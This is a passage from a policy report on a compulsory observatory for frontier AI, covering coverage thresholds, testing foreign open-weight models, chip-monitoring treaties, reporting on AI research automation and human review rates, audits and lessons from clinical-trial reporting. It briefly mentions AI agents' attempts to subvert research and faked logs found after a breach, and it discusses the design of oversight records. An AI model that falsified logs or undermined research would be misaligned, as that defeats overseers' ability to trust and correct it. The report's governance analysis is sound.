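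A developer can also get much the same ability with far less computation through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose a student model with 100 billion active parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens generated by Birch. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations, one-fifteenth of Birch's pre-training. Generating the tokens takes another 10^25, so a threshold of 10^25, like the EU's, would cover the student only if those operations counted. A threshold of 10^26 would miss it either way. The student might not equal Birch at everything, but small models can come close. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments dropped them, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is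 Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

Better algorithms have a similar effect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A year after Birch, an equally able model might need between 1.5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations.

At least one leading model was already far below the American compute threshold. The California report listed DeepSeek-R1 among its examples of frontier models, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the model's training at about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is one twenty-fifth of the threshold California adopted a few months after the report, and also below the EU's.

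The American threshold will soon cover many models that are not at the frontier. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators could raise the threshold to cover fewer models, but then more of the efficient developers would fall below it.

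### Spending, revenue and measured capability

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems, few enough for a small office to know well. Frontier companies also change less often than frontier models, so legislators wouldn't need to revise the threshold as often.

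A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by booking research as a product cost, dividing it among affiliates or using computers that a parent company or a government provides cheaply. Officials can deal with some of this by reading accounts, and many of them are better at that than at judging a training run. They couldn't do much about a laboratory that reaches the frontier cheaply, because its spending really would be below the threshold.

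Revenue is the easiest figure to check, but it is the least informative about capability. A threshold based on revenue alone would cover supermarket chains and miss research laboratories with little revenue. SB 53 applies its revenue threshold only to frontier developers, which avoids covering unrelated businesses. Revenue is still a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a company can handle.

Coverage could depend on measured capability, which is what an observatory is meant to track. Maldonado wants Congress to tell CAISI to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The China-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no numerical threshold for parameters or computation. A capability-based definition works for a report, but a company has to know whether the law applies to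 it before it starts work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more serious objection. If a dangerous test result brings a company under regulation, the company has a good reason not to run the test. Dangerous abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. An observatory would also need test results to decide which companies had to supply test results. OpenAI's blueprint uses capability thresholds for its periodic assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out in its markup of OpenAI's text that the definitions of those thresholds are much less developed than the section on overriding state laws.

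Capability works better as a supplement to a computation threshold than as the main test for coverage. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes an example in the EU, which can add models below its computation threshold case by case.

### Four hard cases

| | Training computation | AI research spending | Revenue | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory with no revenue | Covered once its training run is large enough | Covered | Missed | Covered if someone tests its models |
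| Model used only internally | Covered if training was large enough | Covered if the developer spends enough | Covered if the developer sells enough of something else | Covered if someone tests it |
| Small company that fine-tunes another's model | Depends on whether the original training counts | Missed | Missed | Covered if the result is capable enough |
| Gain from tools or run-time computation | Missed | Covered if the developer spends enough | Covered if the developer earns enough | Covered if testers use the same tools and budget |

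A frontier laboratory could have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would treat it as a frontier developer, but not a large one because it had no revenue. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would have to disclose only basic facts about a model, and only when it released one. A spending threshold would cover the company as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion in a year.

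If a developer's duties begin at release, no threshold will cover a model used only inside the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that uses a powerful model only to make money on financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the company's staff and its other models, some of which might fall below any computation threshold. An observatory should therefore be able to ask a covered developer about all its important models, large or small.

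Fine-tuning adapts an existing model through further training. It typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A start-up with ten employees could use 10^24 operations to adapt an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. If the original training counts towards a threshold of 10^26, the start-up becomes a frontier developer. *Practical Principles* would exclude the computation behind existing open resources, which seems fair to the start-up. But a rich company could then use 9 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning on the same model and stay below the threshold, although the finished model took 2.9 × 10^26 operations in total.

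Capability gains at run time are the hardest for a rule based on computation to catch. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. Every regime the paper compares counts training computation, and none imposes duties based on computation at run time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that thresholds designed before reasoning models existed would have missed the first such models, even though they were plainly at the frontier.

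*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests including run-time computation in any measure of performance. That makes sense for a test, but a coverage threshold based on run-time computation would mostly measure popularity. A mediocre chatbot with 100 million users would use far more computation than a brilliant research agent with ten. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is simpler, because a developer that is already covered stays covered whether its latest gain came from a bigger model, better tools or a hundred small models working together.

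The best rule would probably combine three tests. A developer would have to take part if its AI research spending exceeded a set amount, if it trained a model above a set amount of computation, or if the office found that one of its models was at or near the frontier. The spending test would bring in the large laboratories early. The computation test would be a check on companies that hid their spending, and the office's own finding would bring in the developer of a future model like DeepSeek-R1. The office should have to publish its reasons for such a finding and allow an appeal, because unpublished criteria have already caused trouble for American companies.

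The figures will need to change regularly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a definition in a statute is harder to challenge in court than one in a regulation, but much harder to pass. Congress could put the three conditions in the statute and let an agency adjust the numbers. Maldonado notes that the European Commission can already amend its threshold, whereas SB 53 only requires the state to reassess its definition each year.

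### Testing models from abroad

Many of the strongest foreign models are Chinese and have downloadable weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far such models lag behind closed ones by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched a model's score on an Artificial Analysis index to when that model's weights became public. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another month had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

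Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on task lengths to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months, and cited an average of about four months from Epoch AI. But all these comparisons use publicly available models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so nobody outside them knows how long the lag behind the real frontier is.

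A national office can test a downloaded model without anyone's permission. It can run its standard tests, give the model better tools, train away the safeguards and keep a copy to test again years later. It can also measure things that companies usually don't disclose. For example, Ivanov calculated the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, using only text from after their knowledge cutoffs. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to be left out because it didn't fit on the available machine, but a government could afford a bigger one.

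Weights reveal much less about how the developer made the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An office could count a model's parameters, but to calculate its training computation it would have to rely on the company's figure for the number of training tokens. It also could not learn whether the company was already using a stronger model internally, or how much of the company's research was being done by AI systems. If a foreign model ran only on its developer's servers, the office would have at most the same access as a customer.

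A government has some leverage over foreign companies that sell to its citizens, but much less over those that post model weights online for free. The EU reaches American developers through their sales there. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban might have hurt some foreign developers, but it wouldn't have made them report anything.

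Compulsory reports from domestic developers would make up for part of this, but only while those developers are ahead. Suppose officials saw Alder's test results in April and Alder went on sale in September. If open models stayed about three months behind closed ones, officials could expect a downloadable model of similar ability around December. They would have about eight months to prepare for a model that anyone could run without safeguards.

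### International routes

Government testers already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the World Internet Conference's report, the network's members have run joint tests, and in February 2026 the network published areas of consensus on automated evaluations. Such cooperation is the most practical way to get comparable results, since countries that agree on a method can share the work. But the network has no power over developers, and China was not among its founding members in 2024.

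The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026, the month of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The panel could give countries without their own testers a common account of the evidence, much as the proposed Global AI Observatory would, but it can't tell them about models that companies haven't disclosed.

Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI, which is too general to show whether it will ever test a model. The World Internet Conference more specifically proposes that countries coordinate evaluations so that results are comparable, starting by exchanging methods and running joint tests. It also proposes checking companies' commitments against their records and their models' behaviour, and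 exploring technical checks such as hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of what it is running.

The contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax. They don't speak for their companies or for the Chinese government, but their involvement suggests that joint testing is at least open to discussion in China. Many governments would need help to take part, since the report found most of the 24 countries it assessed relatively weak in technical evaluation and verification.

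Direct talks between the United States and China could achieve more, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two governments had agreed to regular talks, and the US also announced a channel for AI incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The incident channel could help in an emergency, but neither government has publicly promised to tell the other what its companies' models can do.

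Each country would also want to check what the other reported, and several researchers have designed treaties that do this by monitoring AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones and check whether the chips were being used to train models or only to run them. This is feasible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a few factories make nearly all of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

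The designs also differ greatly in where they set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four specify thresholds, and their limits for banned training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Two of the four would ban Birch's pre-training run outright, while the other two would allow it with a licence or monitoring.

Two countries could agree to share capability information without banning anything. Each could declare its largest training runs and let the other compare the declarations with chip use in known data centres. This could expose a large undeclared run, but it wouldn't show what the model could do, so the countries would still need joint tests or access to each other's test results. Barnett cautions that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may not suit systems in which companies report their own results.

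Even a modest agreement would leave some AI development unmonitored. States may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, smuggled chips leave no formal record, and developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites. Barnett thinks a government could later reverse a refusal to allow inspections, but considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. As training gets more efficient, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips to detect the same model, so the longer governments take to negotiate an agreement based on counting chips, the harder it will be to verify.

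## What would be reported, how often, and who would check it?

A law that requires some developers to take part must also specify what they report. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the most detailed proposal so far. Developers would file confidential figures on AI research automation every quarter, and again within four business days if that automation changed materially. An observatory would also need data on training, test results and internal models, some of which would be much easier to check than the rest.

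### Training, forecasts and tests

A report on training computation should cover planned and current runs as well as finished ones. Officials would then know about Alder in January. Training computation is probably the easiest item to audit, because an inspector can compare the reported figure with chip records and data-centre bills.

Officials would need the figures for each model as well as the total. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how AI is changing the company's own research, gives an example. On 7 August, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure computers. The next week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Officials who saw only the total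 would have noticed little change, and they might have thought that OpenAI had cut back sharply on training if they had seen only Astra's figure.

Before training a model, developers could also report what they expect it to be able to do. They can base these forecasts partly on scaling laws, which relate the resources used in training to the model's resulting ability. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, includes scaling laws among the information that companies should share.

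Nobody can audit a forecast on the day a company makes it, but an office can store it and check it later. Suppose Alder's developer predicts a time horizon of five to eight hours and the April tests show 12 hours. Officials would then have good reason to distrust the company's forecast for Alder's successor and to test that model early. A company could avoid being wrong by giving a range too wide to be useful. The office could discourage this by asking for ranges that should contain the result 90% of the time, and by recording both their width and their accuracy.

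Results on common tests would let officials compare companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a GovAI paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), proposes 14 measures. It rates tests of research ability as highly feasible and not very sensitive, because companies usually want to publish strong results. Companies may leave out weak results, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory.

The office could catch false results by repeating only a sample of the tests. If a company misreported 5 of its 50 results and officials repeated 10 tests chosen at random, they would have a 69% chance of picking at least one false result. If both did this every quarter for a year, the chance would rise to about 99%. These figures assume that officials can test the same version of the model with the same tools, and that repeating a test would expose a false result.

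That condition is hardest to meet for models in internal use, because a company can retrain them at any time. The office could require developers to keep a digital fingerprint of each version's weights, and then choose a version from the company's usage records instead of accepting the one the company offers. Fist and colleagues also want to know how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Officials would then know how much they were missing by looking only at products.

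What an internal model can do depends on its permissions as well as its abilities. Chan and colleagues suggest listing the actions that AI systems are allowed to take without human approval, such as launching a large training run. An auditor could compare the list with the permissions set on the company's computers.

### AI research automation

Americans for Responsible Innovation gives research automation its own reporting system for three reasons. Automation could speed up progress in every dangerous field at once, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. People may also oversee less of the work as AI does more of it. Finally, experts disagree about whether automated research will lead to runaway progress or soon stall, and companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

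Under the blueprint, the law would set four broad categories of AI research, and a regulator would write the detailed measurement rules. For each category, a developer would report the share of its computing devoted to autonomous work. It could supplement this figure with its own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had done. Putting the computing figure first is sensible because an inspector can check computing records but can't easily check a guess about how long a person would have taken.

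The share of computing could still mislead. Suppose a company uses 10% of its computing to run research agents, and then a new model does the same work with a third of the computing. The share falls to a little over 3%, although AI is doing as much of the research as before. The share is also a poor measure of how important the agents' work is. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, but an agent might need very little computing to choose the company's next research direction.

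Developers would also have to report how much of the AI's work people examine. Suppose Alder writes 10,000 changes to the company's code each week and engineers review 2,000 of them, or 20%. If Alder's output rises to 40,000 and the engineers still review 2,000, the rate falls to 5%. That drop would be a useful warning even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

A company could keep the rate high by counting a quick glance as a review, so the blueprint includes a test of whether oversight is meaningful. The test covers whether people can and do step in before the company uses the AI's work, have time to assess each action given the volume, have the information and resources to judge safety, and keep real control over autonomous decisions. An auditor can check time and volume fairly easily, but it is much harder to establish whether an engineer understood the code.

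Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures because none is reliable alone. They consider four especially promising for confidential reports to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, AI's attempts to subvert research, how a company allocates its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. The table lists three of these alongside ARI's measures and OpenAI's published success rates.

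| Measure | What a rise may mean | How it could mislead | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing doing autonomous work | AI is doing more of the research | Falls when models become cheaper to run | Computing records |
| Share of AI's work that people review | Oversight is improving | A glance may count as a review | Review records and samples of the work |
| Share of tasks that AI completes unaided | Agents need less help | Researchers may start handing over easier tasks | Records of sampled tasks |
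| Computing's share of research spending | Machines are replacing labour | Chip prices and salaries also affect it | Company accounts |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI has more influence on what the company builds | Relies mainly on staff surveys | Decision records and interviews |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Models need closer oversight | Better detection also raises the count | Incident records |

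ARI borrowed its timetable from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires listed companies to report every quarter and after important events. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed using the SEC's own forms, with an item for AI incidents and a section on AI in annual reports. It recommended that companies focus on material effects rather than "abstract capabilities". That focus suits investors, but an observatory would also need to know about capabilities, preferably before they affected profits.

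*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that ARI's proposed disclosures would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. At the time, Jay Clayton's task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

### What the voluntary figures look like

OpenAI's September report shows how much a company can measure when it chooses to. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

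These figures show that the way people work is changing rapidly, but they don't measure how much faster the research is going. An agent may spend eight hours on a task that a person would have finished in one, or wouldn't have bothered to do. Spending also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model. OpenAI acknowledges that the easiest data to collect are often hard to interpret, and that other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, could hold back overall progress.

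Success rates are more useful to an observatory. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents given tasks that would take a person two to four hours completed an estimated 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, emphasises how uneven the results were. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An average of the two success rates would describe neither kind of work well.

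A company's reported success rate can depend heavily on how it counts successes. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose a company's judge can classify 700 of 1,000 tasks and finds that 322 of those, or 46%, were unaided successes. The true rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on the other 300. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. An observatory could ask for the number of uncertain cases and have each new model repeat a fixed set of old tasks.

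Google DeepMind's October report gives a very different impression. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but the company's AI progress had not sped up significantly. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

Officials can't tell from Google's and OpenAI's reports which company has automated more of its research. Google's 88% and OpenAI's 54% are not comparable measures of how often agents need help, because Google counted changes to code, while OpenAI counted research tasks of a certain length, including failures. Google's engineers may also intervene more often out of caution.

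Anthropic has published another kind of evidence, from a project on an open problem in AI safety. Fist and colleagues report that its models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days. The result is impressive, but it comes from one project, and companies are more likely to publicise their models' successes than their failures.

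The trackers disagreed about the overall pace too. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR used a simple forecasting model to estimate that AI would automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. These results could all be right if automation has so far made up for other things getting harder. Checking this would require figures on computing, staff and automation from each company over the same months.

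Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much more of this information. Building on a January workshop report, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, and on other research, they propose five categories:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them
- abilities needed for AI research
- each company's use of automation
- how it manages the risks, and any incidents
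- the documents that describe how its models should behave

They would make only the last two compulsory, along with whistleblower protection. For the rest, they want employees and industry groups to revive the norm of open publication. They argue that leading companies already understand most of the general science, and that the public interest in research automation outweighs commercial sensitivity. Their criteria for good policy include avoiding a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, which may explain why they don't want a broader legal duty.

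If companies published these figures, outside researchers could find mistakes that officials had missed. But a voluntary norm is least likely to hold in a company that has suddenly pulled ahead by automating its research, and that is the company whose figures an observatory would need most. OpenAI, which publishes more of these figures than most, says that it and other companies should be "required to publicly track" their progress towards systems that improve themselves.

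### How old would the figures be?

ARI leaves the filing deadline to the regulator, but 45 days after each quarter ends would be a plausible choice. The filing for January to March would then arrive by 15 May, and the next one by 14 August. On 13 August, the office's newest figures could therefore describe 31 March, four and a half months earlier.

That delay matters because some measures of research ability have been changing very fast. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models use experiments to solve research problems. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same in every test, runs the experiments, so that the quality of the model's research decisions can be separated from its programming skill.

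Each model had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip for each of eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts. At least two of them attempted each problem under the same limits, and the best attempt served as the comparison. A model that matches the score of that attempt with half the computing has an efficiency of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had an efficiency of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

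The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The growth over any delay is:

growth = 2^(age of the figures / doubling time)

If efficiency doubles every three months, figures that are four and a half months old could be too low by a factor of 2^(4.5/3), or about 2.8. A company whose best model had an efficiency of 2 in the last filing could now have one with an efficiency of nearly 6.

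The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so growth over the delay could be as little as 1.9-fold or as much as 6.3-fold. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that final scores, regardless of how much computing a model used, had doubled only every 14.6 months. At that rate, a model's score would rise by about 24% during the four-and-a-half-month delay, and officials could probably accept that.

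Quarterly averages would make the figures even older. An average for January to March mostly reflects mid-February, six months before 13 August. An efficiency that doubled every three months would have grown about fourfold in that time. The regulator could avoid this added delay by asking for the value on the last day of the quarter, or for monthly values within each filing.

In the Alder example, the April test results and the start of internal use in May would both fall in the second quarter, so the company could wait until 14 August to report them. By then, staff would have been using the model for about three months and it would be a few weeks from going on sale, so a quarterly report alone would give officials little warning.

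Under ARI's plan, the four-day filing could bring some of this news forward to April or May. It would work well for a sudden event, such as an agent completing a whole research project by itself for the first time, but less well for steady growth, because there might be no single day on which the automation had changed "materially". The regulator could solve this by requiring a developer to file whenever a key measure had risen 50% since its last report. A quantity that doubled every three months would then trigger a filing every seven or eight weeks.

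The four days begin when the company discovers the change, so a developer that rarely measured itself could rarely report. The rules would need to say how often companies must measure, perhaps every month and before any new model went into wide internal use. Monthly filings due ten days after the month ended would limit growth during the delay to about 36%, instead of 2.8-fold. Monthly filing would also mean more work, but computers would do most of it if companies collected the figures automatically.

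### Checking the filings

A developer could make mistakes in its figures or leave out something embarrassing. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that audits should be compulsory and independent, and that outsiders should examine models before both internal and external deployment. Outsiders can check models and reports in several ways, which catch different problems.

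Government testers can repeat a developer's evaluations, which is the best check on a claim about a model's abilities. They can also compare all the companies because they see everyone's models. But a test can't show how much of a company's research Alder did last month, and testers may never learn about a model the company hasn't mentioned.

Inspectors could compare the reported share of autonomous computing with records of which jobs ran on which chips, and look for large jobs that don't match any declared model. ARI would require developers to keep these records and would penalise them for failing to or for knowingly making false statements. The blueprint would also give each company a standing oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

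Inspectors would need year-round access to more than a selection of files. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research could examine 18 days of activity, which was enough to reveal faked logs but not to trace the problem to its beginning. Inspectors would also need records that the agents under investigation could not alter.

Private verification organisations could add staff and expertise, but a company that pays its own examiner may prefer one that finds few problems. Under ARI's plan, the government would do all the examinations at first. Later, if enough qualified organisations existed for a particular risk, it would share the work with one chosen by the developer. In the final phase, the developer would choose one private examiner and the government would assign a second. A large difference between the two examiners' findings would prompt a review.

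Developers would pay the fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the examiners. No examiner could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and the examiners would change periodically. These rules would be stricter than any that now apply to METR's work for Anthropic's system cards, where METR relies largely on its own policies to stay independent.

The cap on revenue might be hard to apply because there may be only five to ten large American developers, and an examiner that specialised in, say, biological weapons might have two or three as clients. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market. It would also restrict people from moving between examiners and the companies they examine. This would reduce conflicts of interest but make it harder for examiners to hire people who understand frontier models, because many of them work for those companies.

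Whistleblowers can reveal what was never written down. An engineer might know that a strong internal model was missing from the filing, or that colleagues were approving hundreds of code changes without reading them. Such reports can't supply a regular series of figures, because they arrive irregularly and the person may know only part of what happened. They are most useful for helping inspectors decide where to look, and ARI would let them prompt a special examination. SB 53 already protects employees who reasonably believe that work poses a catastrophic danger, but it might not cover someone who knew only that a company had misstated its automation figures, unless the misstatement broke the law. The law establishing an observatory should explicitly protect that person.

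### Who would see the filings?

Under ARI's blueprint, the filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. Developers would publicly summarize only their work on safety, evaluation and oversight, which is less commercially sensitive. The government would publish an annual report combining all the companies' figures.

An annual report of combined figures would protect trade secrets, but it could be badly out of date for a public debate about a fast-moving technology. A quarterly summary would be more useful, and the office would have the data for it. Combining the figures would not fully hide individual companies' results, however. If only two developers contributed to a figure, each could subtract its own result and learn the other's. The office would have to withhold such figures or give wide ranges.

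The office would also have to guard the filings closely, because a record of how every American developer divided its computing power would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments. It could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive records at the company and keeping only the results. It would still need secure storage for test tasks and unpublished scores, especially scores that revealed a dangerous ability.

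Confidentiality would make honest reporting less risky for companies, as would ARI's rule against penalising a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. A company could also correct its own mistakes in good faith without a penalty. But a filing could still show that a developer had broken its own safety framework or, in an extreme case, lead the government to use the emergency powers in the same blueprint. Companies would therefore still have some reason to describe a worrying result as mildly as possible, so the underlying figures matter more than the summary.

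### Staff and cost

Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, with 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has proposed between $50 million and $100 million. Congress allowed at most $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, so even $50 million would be at least five times as much.

If there were ten large developers, 184 people would be about 18 for each, or fewer after excluding managers and anyone with other duties. That might be enough for a small team inside each company and a shared group to run the common tests. But Fist and colleagues also propose that CAISI advise on export controls, write guidelines and help develop ways to verify international agreements. They call their figure a minimum and say that managing a response to automated AI research would probably require substantially more.

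The proposed budget is about $457,000 per employee, which has to cover salaries, offices, security and computing. OpenAI's November report put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, at list prices that are probably well above what the AI costs OpenAI to run. Still, CAISI would struggle to give its testers as much AI as the developers' own researchers use. The law could make each developer supply the computing for official tests of its own models, provided the company couldn't see the tasks.

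An office that only received filings and checked a sample would need far fewer people than one that tested every version of every model. It could start with records the companies already keep and add its own tests as it hired. ARI expects that the government could maintain enough expertise but might not have enough people to examine every developer continuously, so ARI would bring in private verifiers. Fist and colleagues care more about CAISI's position than its size. They want it to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside the companies, where they could learn about major research projects and internal models without waiting for the next filing.

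## Is one compulsory body better than many voluntary ones?

An observatory with inspectors, regular filings and its own testers would cost tens of millions of dollars a year and intrude on every leading developer. To justify that, it would have to learn things that METR, UK AISI and the other trackers can't learn with the developers' consent. Experience in other fields suggests that compulsion can reveal such things, but only if someone enforces it.

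### The case for a mandate

Capability tracking is partly a search for the most capable model, so one absent company can make the record badly wrong. Most statistics are less sensitive to a few missing answers. If 50 of 1,000 shops ignore a survey of retail sales, the average hardly changes. But if ten AI developers were equally likely to be in the lead and one stayed out, the record would miss the leader 10% of the time. The real risk is probably higher, because a company that has just pulled ahead has more to hide than the others.

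A mandate would also keep developers from losing customers because they were candid. Suppose the companies behind Alder and Birch both suspect that their new models could help someone attack power grids. Alder's developer runs a careful test, finds the ability and tells officials, who ask it to delay the release. Birch's developer doesn't run the test, and takes Alder's customers. If both had to run the same test in the same month, neither could gain an advantage by skipping it.

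Evidence from medicine suggests that compulsion changes which results appear as well as how many. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind the approval of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that the law didn't cover, and for all 41 that it did. Of the trials it didn't cover, 29 did not have positive results. Ten of those never appeared in a journal, and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation. All six such trials under the law appeared in a journal, only one with a misleading interpretation. The numbers are small, and this is close to a best case because the sponsors were seeking approval from the agency that enforces the law.

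The other benefits are more practical. Officials would have comparable results for Alder and Birch, and they could have them in April instead of September. One office would also duplicate less work. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that when many international bodies deal with AI, each has to find its own machine learning experts, who are in short supply. National testers each have to find their own experts too.

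### Clinical trials

The 2007 law has worked much less well for trials in general. Sponsors must post results within a year of collecting the last data on a trial's main outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. The on-time rate had not improved for over a year and was lowest, at 31%, for the US government's own trials.

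The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day, but its website shows no such fines in the past five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*. DeVito and colleagues thought this lack of enforcement probably explained the poor compliance. In March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting duty still had no results. In October, the agency sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

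A weakly enforced duty still seems better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined British universities' trials on the same American register. The researchers counted nearly all of these trials as outside the law. Only 1.6% had reported in line with the World Health Organization's best practice, and about nine in ten had no results on the register. The universities may have published some results elsewhere, so the contrast with 41% probably exaggerates the law's effect.

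Compulsory filing doesn't guarantee accuracy. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the register's entries with articles in leading journals about late-stage trials. They found at least one discrepancy in the results for 74% of the trials.

AI developers resemble the sponsors that comply best. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with the most trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. But an AI office would need near-perfect compliance. If each of ten developers had a 90% chance of filing on time in any quarter, all ten would file on time in only about 35% of quarters. Medicine can tolerate more gaps, because doctors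 can often consult several trials of the same drug.

An observatory should copy the trial register's practice of having sponsors register a trial around the time it starts, so that anyone can see later if the results are missing. If developers had to register their tests for dangerous abilities before running them, officials would know which results to ask for.

### Cyberattacks

For years, the US government relied on companies to volunteer information about cyberattacks. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). Operators of essential services will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

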